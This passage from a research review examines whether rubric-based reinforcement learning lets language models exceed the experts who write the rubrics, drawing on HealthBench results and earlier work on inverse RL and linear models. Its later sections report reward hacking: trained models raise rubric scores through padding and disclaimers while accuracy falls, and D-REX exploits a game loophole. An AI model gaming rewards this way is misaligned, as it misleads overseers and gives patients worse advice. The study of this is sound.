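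So even plain imitation can produce a model that knows more than any of its experts. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which presumably means finding something that nobody could assemble from what the experts know. To find such things, a model has to try things itself and get a signal about which ones worked.

### How accurate the reward has to be

Inverse reinforcement learning supplies such a signal. It infers from demonstrations what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, expresses this as a reward, and trains a policy to maximise it. Brown and colleagues asked how accurate the estimated reward must be for the policy to beat the demonstrator. Their Theorem 1 guarantees this if

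$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the gap in true performance between the best possible policy $\pi^*$ and the demonstrations $D$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the difference between the trained policy's behaviour and the best policy's, measured in the features that the reward uses. The largest error in the estimated reward is $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem assumes that the estimated reward is a weighted sum of features. A rubric score has that form, with the criteria as the features.

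For a single answer there are no later steps, so $\gamma$ is zero and the last term is twice the largest reward error. If training also finds the answer with the highest estimated reward, the feature term drops out. The estimated reward can be too low for the best answer by at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ and too high for another answer by at most the same amount, so the answer with the highest estimated reward can be worse than the best one by at most twice that error.

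Suppose the best possible answer has a true quality of 0.9 and the rubric authors' own answer has 0.6. The policy is certain to beat the authors if the rubric score is always off by less than 0.15, which is half the 0.3 gap. If the authors' answer is worth 0.85, the error has to stay below 0.025 for the same guarantee. The closer the authors' answer is to the best possible one, the more accurate their rubric has to be. In the bicarbonate rubric, one mistaken criterion with a weight of 5 could shift an answer's score by 5/22, or about 0.23.

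The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A rubric can badly misjudge terrible answers without harm, provided they still score below the good ones. It can also underrate the best answer and still lead the policy to an answer better than the authors' own. A rubric that fails the condition therefore loses the theorem's guarantee but doesn't necessarily cap the model.

The same reasoning limits many expert rubrics. If the authors' own answer earns full marks, training on the rubric can't guarantee a model that beats them, because a policy that always gave that answer would already have the highest score. If the authors can't fully satisfy their rubric, it could at least give a higher score to an answer better than any of theirs.

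### Rewards that extend past the best demonstration

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) showed that a reward inferred from poor demonstrations can lead to good performance. Its method, T-REX, takes ranked demonstrations and trains a neural network to assign more total reward to the higher-ranked demonstration in any pair. A policy then learns to maximise this reward. For instance, if the better demonstrations of a driving game get further along the road, the network may learn to reward distance, and the policy can then drive further than any demonstration did.

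T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, and in four it more than doubled that demonstration's score. In the eighth, Hero, it scored nothing, against the best demonstration's 13,235. The learned reward was probably inaccurate for play unlike the demonstrations. Mistakes in the ranking did less damage. When online workers ranked pairs of demonstrations, 63% to 88% of their rankings were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

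D-REX, the later method that accompanied the theorem, produces a ranking without anyone having to rank the demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, then mixes in more and more random actions. More randomness usually means worse play, so D-REX ranks the results by how much randomness they contain. It beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, although on one game it did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

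These results show that a policy can outperform the demonstrator it learned from. But most of the demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs, which left much room for improvement. Specialists who write rubrics may leave much less. A rubric score also can't exceed 1, whereas the reward in T-REX can keep rising beyond the best demonstration.

### The ceiling on human judgement

Replacing demonstrations with judgements may move the limit without removing it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that relying on human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". If the expert underrates a strategy, the agent can't discover that it is good.

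Their alternative is a grounded reward, which comes from what happens in the world. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good. An expert who approves of the recipe is predicting how the cake will turn out. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

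Their essay presents no experiment that measures the ceiling. But the mechanism is the same as in a false rejection, and a fixed rubric is an especially clear case of prejudgement because it can't change in response to a surprising answer, as a rater's opinion can. "Impenetrable" is still too strong for criteria that merely give no credit for a new strategy, because they don't push the policy away from it.

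Grounded rewards aren't available for every task either. The consequences of a cancer treatment or a contract may take years to appear, and a faster signal may be a poor stand-in for what matters. For example, a health assistant rewarded for lowering its users' resting heart rates could do so by recommending beta blockers to people who don't need them.

### When judging is easier than doing

Judgement can still improve a model a great deal if judging an answer is easier than producing one. One example from mathematics is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking a proposed route is easy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports language models that learned to check such routes accurately without being able to produce them.

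*ReSyn* (2026) tests a situation closer to that of a rubric author. It compares training data for which a language model solves each reasoning problem with data for which the model only writes a program that checks solutions. Training on the checkers raised the score on a reasoning benchmark by about 14% in relative terms, compared with about 4% for training on the model's answers. A third version, which also relied on code, improved the score about as much as training on the checkers did but learned more slowly, so part of the advantage may come from using code.

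The evidence is less direct for open-ended writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that when Qwen3 models chose among several of their own drafts of creative writing, the chosen draft was better than what they produced in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. Choosing among drafts can't produce anything better than the best of them, but the model's writing improved when its own judgements served as the training reward. This kind of training can make the quality of a rare good draft typical, and later drafts can then improve on it.

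In practice, reinforcement learning with a reward model often does better than training the policy directly on people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that under idealised assumptions it should do no better. They point out that a reward model can't contain more information than the preferences it was trained on, and that sampling from the policy doesn't add any. Of the explanations they examined for the improvement, the best supported was that judging an output can be simpler than producing one. The reward model is then easier to learn, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that do well under a simple reward.

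The same reasoning applies to rubrics. A rubric can't give the policy more information than its authors put into it, but that doesn't limit what the policy has already learned from training on a large part of the internet. A criterion such as "cites the most recent relevant trial" can reward the policy for citing a trial that the criterion's author has never heard of, if the verifier can confirm that the trial fits the criterion.

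*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) takes the opposing view that a model "cannot climb above the discrimination ability of its judge", but its own simulation suggests a milder limit. When a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, picking the top-scoring candidate out of 4,096 gave about half the improvement that a perfect judge would have given. In the simulation, the imperfect judge gets the same fraction of the perfect judge's improvement however many candidates there are, so adding candidates still leads to better choices, but progress is slower.

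The simulation leaves out candidates that exploit the judge's mistakes. According to the paper, earlier experiments with learned reward models showed that heavy optimisation can keep raising the score while true quality peaks and then falls. That kind of ceiling depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against the judge, as well as on the judge's knowledge.

How much easier it is to judge an answer than to produce one also varies between criteria in the same rubric. A grader with no medical training can check whether an answer about bicarbonate uses the patient's weight, but deciding whether a smaller first dose would be safer may take as much medical knowledge as proposing it.

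### What rubric training inherits from imitation

Rubric training avoids the most basic limit of behavior cloning because the policy doesn't learn by copying experts' answers. Suppose several rubric authors agree on 20 criteria, but their own answers typically meet only 12. A policy cloned from those answers would also tend to meet about 12. Under the rubric, an answer that meets 13 scores higher than one that meets 12, even if no author has ever written one that meets 13.

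Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, tried both approaches with about 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's ideal answers cut the model's score on a harder set of questions from 0.1988 to 0.0004. Reinforcement learning with the physicians' rubrics raised the score from 0.147 to 0.446.

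The difference is very large, but it doesn't measure how far each method limits a model to the experts' knowledge. A score of almost zero suggests that fine-tuning damaged the model, not that it brought the model down to the physicians' level. Ye and colleagues link the drop to training on answers without any written reasoning. They also tested the fine-tuned model with its reasoning mode turned off, and used a different grader for each pair of scores. The test favours training on physicians' criteria, because it consists of such criteria. A more useful result from the same study is that the model's score rose to 0.500 when it graded its own answers against the rubrics during training, higher than when a fixed copy of the original model graded them. The model didn't need a more capable grader, because the rubrics already specified what to look for.

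Rubrics can also pool expertise, and if specialists write the criteria for their own fields, the result resembles skill selection. Sampling a cloned policy at low temperature favors what most experts do over one expert's odd habit, but one author's odd criterion in a rubric goes straight into the reward unless somebody reviews it. Other experts can catch that kind of error in review, but neither review nor low-temperature sampling removes a mistake that the whole profession shares.

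Even so, a criterion rewards any answer that has a given property, however it is worded. How much freedom this gives the policy depends on where the property came from. When rubric authors take their criteria from one reference answer, the policy is again partly limited by that answer, as it would be in imitation. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their rubrics depends on the quality of the references. Under the bicarbonate rubric, a policy can explain the dose better than the reference answer did, but it loses marks if it recommends a better dose.

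## Comparing a trained model with the experts who write rubrics

Physicians score well below full marks on rubrics that physicians wrote, and recent models score higher than physicians do. The most direct comparison uses HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks that OpenAI released in April 2026. The tasks come from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot about patient care, documentation and medical research, and each has its own physician-written rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access wrote answers that scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace where it can search the medical literature.

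The choice of tasks probably worked against the models. In about a third of the tasks, physicians had looked for a model's weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The standard scoring also adjusts for length, which limits what a model can gain by writing more. However, OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. Not every model beat the physicians. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.20 scored 36.1.

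Without the workspace, GPT-5.4 led the physicians by only 4.4 points, and details of the set-up can change a score by that much. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a pipeline in which several Gemini models search medical databases, consult specialist prompts and check the final answer. Its score rose by 5 to 6 points when it received the whole conversation instead of only the last message. The final version scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Effects of this size could explain the 4.4-point lead, but are unlikely to explain the 15.3-point lead GPT-5.4 had inside the workspace.

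Most later systems have scored higher still. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model built on Kimi-K2.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for the company's newer models at Astra's launch.

| Who or what wrote the answers | Reported | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | April 2026 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April 2026 | 59.0 |
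| Cruz and Rey-Blanco's pipeline, with no fine-tuning | May 2026 | 62.7 |
| *Cura 1T* | July 2026 | 66.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63.4 |

Different teams produced these figures with different settings, so the order of the top few systems means little. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also developed their pipeline over many versions while studying its failures on the same 525 tasks, which probably raised its score.

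The original HealthBench had already produced a similar result. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to the benchmark's examples. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) report that the physicians' answers in HealthBench do not score highly under the benchmark's own rubrics. They therefore gave these answers to their rubric-writing system as examples rather than as ideal answers.

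These low scores are evidence against the simplest version of the target reading. If a rubric only described the answer its authors would have written, their own answers should earn nearly full marks. But a physician's answer may be scored on criteria that other physicians wrote. Each rubric could then still describe its own author's answer, and the low scores would partly reflect disagreement between physicians. To distinguish these explanations, a study would need to have each author answer the question before writing the rubric, then score that answer with it.

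### When other physicians compare the answers

A higher rubric score may mean that a model's medical advice is better, or only that it covers more of the points in the rubric. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison that depends less on a checklist. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with several models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all.

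The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality it assessed: accuracy, communication, completeness, following instructions and helpfulness for health decisions. It also found fewer specific failures in the model's responses, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for information the answer depended on.

This is better evidence that the model's answers are good than a rubric score is, because panel members could give credit for things nobody had listed in advance. But it isn't fully independent of rubrics. OpenAI turns physicians' feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria, so the panel and the model's developers probably looked for similar things. The panel also rated completeness, which is easy for models to achieve.

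The format also suits the model. Physicians rarely give advice in one long written reply to a stranger. They usually ask the patient questions and decide what to say next based on the answers. A physician who doesn't ask for more context in a written reply might well have asked for it in a consultation. Practice at writing chat answers could therefore account for part of the difference, but neither comparison measures how much.

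If the panel's ratings are right, the model isn't capped at the answers physicians normally write, only possibly at what they can recognise.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested rubric training more directly in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had a language model extract research goals and grading criteria from published papers, then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model to grade the plans. In 225 hours of assessment, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the criteria.

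Rubric training therefore produced plans that experts liked better, without a verifier stronger than the model. But the experts compared the model only with its earlier version, so the result leaves open whether it could plan better than the researchers whose papers supplied the criteria.

### Why experts fall short of their own criteria

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, which helps rubric authors. OpenAI's physicians review sample answers from models and point out what is missing, while a physician writing a full reply has to remember every requirement at once.

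In the original HealthBench study, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) also showed some physicians answers from OpenAI's models and asked them to write better ones. As scored by the rubrics, the physicians improved on answers from the September 2024 models but not on those from the April 2025 models. Physicians' criteria could still distinguish good answers from poor ones even when physicians could no longer raise the scores themselves.

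A rubric can also combine criteria from several people. Suppose three physicians each contribute eight different criteria, and each physician's answer meets all eight of their own and half of the other sixteen. Each physician then scores 16 out of 24, or 67%, without making a mistake. A model that learns to meet all 24 scores 100% using only what the group already knew. Something similar may have happened in a smaller test that The Decoder reports. For each of 355 examples, three physicians independently specified the correct sources, and ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human physicians did.

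Training a model on even one author's rubric can lead to better answers than that author gives, because the verifier applies every criterion to every answer, while people apply their own standards less consistently. For example, a physician who believes that patients should always hear the warning signs will sometimes forget to mention them at the end of a long day.

Psychologists studied this effect long before language models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had decided from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's judgements, using the same test scores but not the true diagnoses. Each formula estimated how much weight the psychologist seemed to give to each score, then applied those weights the same way to every patient. Most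 of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

The gain was small. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports an average correlation with the true diagnosis of 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. The best linear formula, fitted to the true diagnoses, reached 0.46, so perfect consistency closed only a sixth of the gap between the psychologists and that formula. Closing the rest required knowing the outcomes, which a rubric author usually can't supply. The formulas improved on the psychologists by removing random error, which is also how an imitator can beat its teachers, but this doesn't correct consistent mistakes. If a psychologist reads a test score the wrong way round, the formula repeats the error.

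Dawes also found that the exact weights hardly mattered. Formulas with random weights of the right sign reached 0.30, and equal weights reached 0.34. A university's admissions committee reached 0.19 when predicting how teachers would later rate the university's graduate students, while a formula based on the committee's judgements reached 0.25 and equal weights reached 0.48. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing what information to consider than at combining it. If this holds for open-ended answers, experts are well suited to writing criteria, and a verifier and a formula to adding up the results. But the studies used a few numerical measures for each case, and a written answer is harder to reduce to such a list.

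MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, chose antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's treatments for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five Stanford specialists and several others. Eight specialists from elsewhere rated the treatments without knowing who or what had proposed them. They could approve a treatment they wouldn't have chosen themselves if they considered it an acceptable alternative.

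The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford specialists. Each received 80 ratings, and the gap between MYCIN and the best specialist was only two ratings, so it is safer to say that MYCIN matched the best specialist and beat the typical one. This matters for rubrics because MYCIN did better than most of the specialists even though it couldn't learn by itself and all its medical knowledge came from the people who built it. A system can therefore beat experts in a fair comparison without containing any knowledge that experts lack.

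### How much ability the model already has

Unlike MYCIN, language models have learned from far more text than any rubric author has read, so rubric training might mainly teach a model to use knowledge it already has. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* by asking four untrained Qwen models to answer medical and science questions with and without the rubric in the prompt.

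| Model | Medicine, prompt only | Medicine, with rubric | Science, prompt only | Science, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 78.0 | 38.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 | 89.8 | 47.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 | 91.6 | 51.5 | 83.6 |

The scores rose by 31 to 46 points without any training. This suggests that the models already had much of the ability they needed but weren't using the right parts of it. That ability had limits, since the smallest model missed 29% of the available medical marks even when given the criteria.

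Some of the improvement may have come from copying, however, because criteria like the one about 150 mEq contain their own answer. A criterion such as "states which drugs the patient should avoid" is more informative, because the model has to name the drugs itself. The 31 to 46 points are therefore an upper limit on how much the model knew, and scoring the two kinds of criteria separately would give a much better estimate.

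Rezaei and colleagues then used this difference for training. The model being trained writes an answer from the prompt alone. A frozen copy of it, which is also given the rubric, computes probabilities for the next word at each point in that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. The method uses no verifier to score the answers and no stronger model. It raised scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, averaged over two tests in each field. Ordinary rubric training with a verifier raised them by almost as much, 5.9 and 4.5 points.

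On new medical questions from the same dataset, both methods produced average gains of 7 to 9 points, compared with about 45 from putting the rubric in the prompt. The comparison is rough because the untrained models scored somewhat lower in the second test. The large difference seems to arise because a trained model doesn't get the rubric for a new question and has to predict what the rubric's author would want. It can learn general habits, such as giving warning signs and asking about other medicines, but most of the specific requirements in its training rubrics don't apply to other patients.

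Other results are consistent with models lacking the right habits, though they don't rule out a lack of knowledge. According to *Cura 1T*, the underlying Kimi model scored 50.3 on HealthBench Professional before any medical training, already above the physicians' score. It lost marks mainly by leaving out required points, not by making errors the rubrics penalise. Its best answer of several was hardly better than its average one, so it was leaving out much the same points each time. Training aimed at these omissions, together with later work on other medical benchmarks, raised the score to 66.2.

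Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results suggest that habit doesn't explain every lost mark. In an early version of their pipeline, 94% of the marks lost on positive criteria were for specialist knowledge. They added facts and scoring systems for particular specialties to the prompts. It is unclear whether the models didn't know these facts or knew them but didn't mention them. More rubric training could help a model mention what it knows, but a model that doesn't know something has to look it up or learn it elsewhere.

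### Where human criteria are still better

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that people write much better rubrics than language models do, even though models have so much relevant knowledge. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, and people have already judged which answer in each pair is better. A language model has to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it writes itself, or with one that human annotators wrote without seeing the answers.

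| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Most of the human rubrics had four to six criteria. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 75.4% of the time with just two human criteria, and 58.0% of the time with a full rubric it wrote itself. Writing more rubrics or revising them repeatedly helped little.

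In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human criteria require an answer to notice this and ask for the rate. The model's criteria check the calculation, so they favour an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks. Any current model can do the calculation and, if asked, would probably notice that the rate is missing, but the model-written rubric lacked the judgement that this mattered more than producing a number. This fits Dawes's conclusion that experts contributed mainly by knowing what to look at.

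The size of the difference is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues built the test. They selected many pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which are especially hard for models. People also supplied both the criteria and the preferences, so both are likely to reflect the same view of what matters. A human rubric would still do well if it contained the same mistakes as the preferences. The result therefore shows that people are better than models at stating what people want, but not necessarily at stating what is best.

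Tkachenko and colleagues tried to improve model-written rubrics by comparing how strong and weak models' answers score on each criterion, then adding and removing criteria. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, their rankings of eight answers to the same question correlated only moderately with rankings from the physicians' HealthBench rubrics, with an average rank correlation of 0.39. The other automatic methods they tried did worse. Training Qwen3.5-9B on these GPT-5.1 rubrics still raised its score on the physicians' criteria by a relative 20.5% on questions it hadn't trained on.

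So a small model can still learn a lot from criteria that rank strong answers quite differently from an expert's criteria. The quality of the criteria probably matters more as the model improves, because its answers then differ mostly in ways that model-written rubrics judge poorly. A model could therefore go beyond its rubric authors in medical detail while still depending on them for what to treat as important.

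### A higher score without more knowledge

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a rubric score can rise without a matching rise in knowledge. The paper introduces a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics in stages. They first proposed criteria based on a sample answer. The proposals from different models were merged, and then a model compared two excellent answers to find criteria that only the very best answers would meet.

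They used these rubrics to train Qwen3-14B, a small model by current standards. They first trained it on the highest-scoring answers from several models, then used reinforcement learning with the rubric score as the reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5 and 46.7 for the official chat version of Qwen3-14B. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on a second open-ended medical test, 83.2 to 80.0.

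The 14-billion-parameter model probably did not have more medical knowledge than GPT-5. Li and colleagues also trained a version on science rubrics and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with definite answers. It scored 58.5, while GPT-5 scored 85.7. On ResearchQA, which is graded with rubrics, the same version beat GPT-5 by 86.2 to 77.6. The training made the model very good at writing the kind of answer that rubrics reward. It also added some knowledge or reasoning ability, since the model scored 38.8 on GPQA-Diamond before the training, but far less than the ResearchQA result alone would suggest.

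The small lead on HealthBench means even less now that many models do well on it. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested eight models of very different strength on the benchmark and left it out of its index because their scores were too close together, with a standard deviation of at most 4 points.

The same caution applies to a physician's lower score. A model could outscore a physician by being more thorough and explaining things better, even if the physician made the better medical decision. Of the 2,331 rubric items and checkpoints that the collaboration classified across its benchmarks, 52% concerned medical accuracy. The others covered qualities such as completeness, practical usefulness, safety and asking for missing information. On HealthBench Professional, all ten leading models did better on patient communication than on clinical decisions, with median scores of 69.1 and 55.5.

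Such scores also don't show that the model's knowledge came from rubrics. GPT-5.4 and its successors had learned from huge amounts of text and many other kinds of training before anyone compared them with physicians, so their results reflect all of that training. To find out what rubric training contributed, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it, as Goel and colleagues and Li and colleagues did.

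To show that a model knows something the experts don't, we need cases where the model and the experts disagree and someone can establish who was right. There were a few such cases in physics, where GPT-6 Astra solved problems that the experts got wrong. A physician's rubric can't provide such a case by itself.

High scores on written answers also don't guarantee good clinical work. In the InclusionMed Collaboration's tests, GPT-6 Astra outscored Claude Fable 5.1 in all six named specialties of HealthBench Professional. But on PhysicianBench, where a model must find information in a patient's records, decide what to do, enter the orders and document them, Astra completed 46 of the 100 cases and Fable 62.

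## Checking for losses that the rubric score hides

A model's answers can get worse while its rubric score goes up. The score covers only what the rubric lists, so detecting such a loss requires a second way of judging the answers. Researchers who tried this in 2026 found that small models gave worse medical answers after rubric training, even though their rubric scores had risen. This is a form of reward hacking, in which training raises the reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls.

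### Judging the same answers with and without the rubric

A rising score can be misleading because the verifier passes answers on criteria they don't meet, or because the rubric omits something important even though the verifier applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate these two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, for which Li and colleagues had language models write all the criteria. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the results.

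The panel applied the same rubrics as the verifier to find the verifier's errors. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, while with the strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

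A better verifier therefore solves much of the first problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also measures reward hacking as the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score. But this gap can't reveal the second problem, because both judges use the same rubric.

The panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts left after excluding ties, the panel switched from the trained model's answer to the original model's when the rubric was removed.

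The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last column shows the changes when the same two models answered HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
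| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The judges' instructions somewhat favoured short answers. Conciseness was one of the five qualities they listed. The judges also had to count false claims, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate would get a lower mark for correctness. That seems fair for medical advice, where an extra false claim can do harm however many true ones accompany it. But a judge that gave more weight to thoroughness might have reached a different overall verdict.

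A likely reason these ratings fell less on HealthBench is that the answers grew less there. They became 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller losses on HealthBench to its rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults. But the rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in these ratings, because the model hadn't trained on them and the judges hadn't seen them.

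Each setting had only one training run, so some of the loss could have been due to chance. However, in *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical data with a different verifier and got an even worse result. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model to the original on only 3.1% of medical prompts. In science the figure was 38.6%, close to the 37.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their strong verifier.

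The average medical answer in this second study grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. When one user asked whether allergies could cause a cough and what medicine would help, the trained model answered and signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen. It then added a note, a longer version of the same advice, and a list of drugs it had already named.

### Why the answers grow

Presence criteria, which reward an answer for including something, carry 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics. Absence criteria, which require an answer to avoid errors or other faults, carry only 8.6%. The imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric author can't name every way an answer might mislead or waste the reader's time.

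The changes in the model's answers followed the rubric's weights. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and an answer can often meet those criteria with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

When the answers to a prompt met more presence criteria during training, they also tended to contain more false claims, with a correlation of 0.20. The share of claims that were false had close to zero correlation with the number of presence criteria met, so the model may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

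These correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused the losses. Ryu and colleagues tested whether it did by changing the reward. Raising the weights of absence criteria increased the win rate against the original model only from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, one for correctness and one for leaving out unnecessary material, increased it to 4.3%. Perhaps the general criteria were too strict to help. They require every claim to be correct and every part to be needed, and if all the long answers in a group fail such a criterion, it gives no training signal.

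A different reward raised the win rate to 68.0%. It combines the rubric score with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary, so that a high value on one can't make up for a very low value on the other. But a sentence counts as necessary only if it contributes enough to meeting the criteria, so a useful point that no rubric author thought of lowers the reward. The ordinary rubric score gives such a point no credit but doesn't penalize it. This remedy for padding may therefore make answers stick more closely to what the rubric authors had in mind.

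### Scores on criteria that physicians agreed on

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested trained models against physicians' criteria instead of a panel's general impressions. It trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts in three separate runs and gave the answers two scores on HealthBench. The coverage score uses the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. The appropriateness score uses 34 consensus criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

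Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The team repeated the smaller model's training, saving checkpoints, and found that most of the drop in appropriateness occurred within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria that applied. Under one of them, an emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

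Physicians wrote the criteria behind both scores, and training used neither set. The model's total score on the detailed criteria rose while its answers failed the shared criteria more often. Training on an expert-written rubric might therefore cause similar losses, although this study trained only on model-written ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring, and its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Physicians' own verdicts vary a lot, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that differences between criteria and between physicians left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. Random disagreement of this kind makes a single verdict unreliable but should largely average out over the 3,140 cases behind the appropriateness score, whereas a judge's consistent bias against long answers would not.

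Two other judges also scored the 4-billion-parameter model lower on appropriateness after training, but they differed widely on how much lower. The score from GPT-5.6-luna fell from 33.7 to 14.4, while the score from Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training verifier, fell from 78.0 to 69.8. The evidence that appropriateness fell is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

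### How easy points can outweigh the decisive one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces much of the loss to the weighted sum. In one training prompt, a patient reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing concrete warning signs earns 10 points, and repeating that the pain followed a car accident earns 8. A policy that struggles with the medical decision can make up the points by restating the question and mentioning common injuries.

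Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion $i$. Under a weighted sum, an increase in $p_i$ is always worth the same, in proportion to the criterion's weight, whatever else the answer gets right. The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the criteria are independent, the value of improving on criterion $i$ in group $k$ becomes

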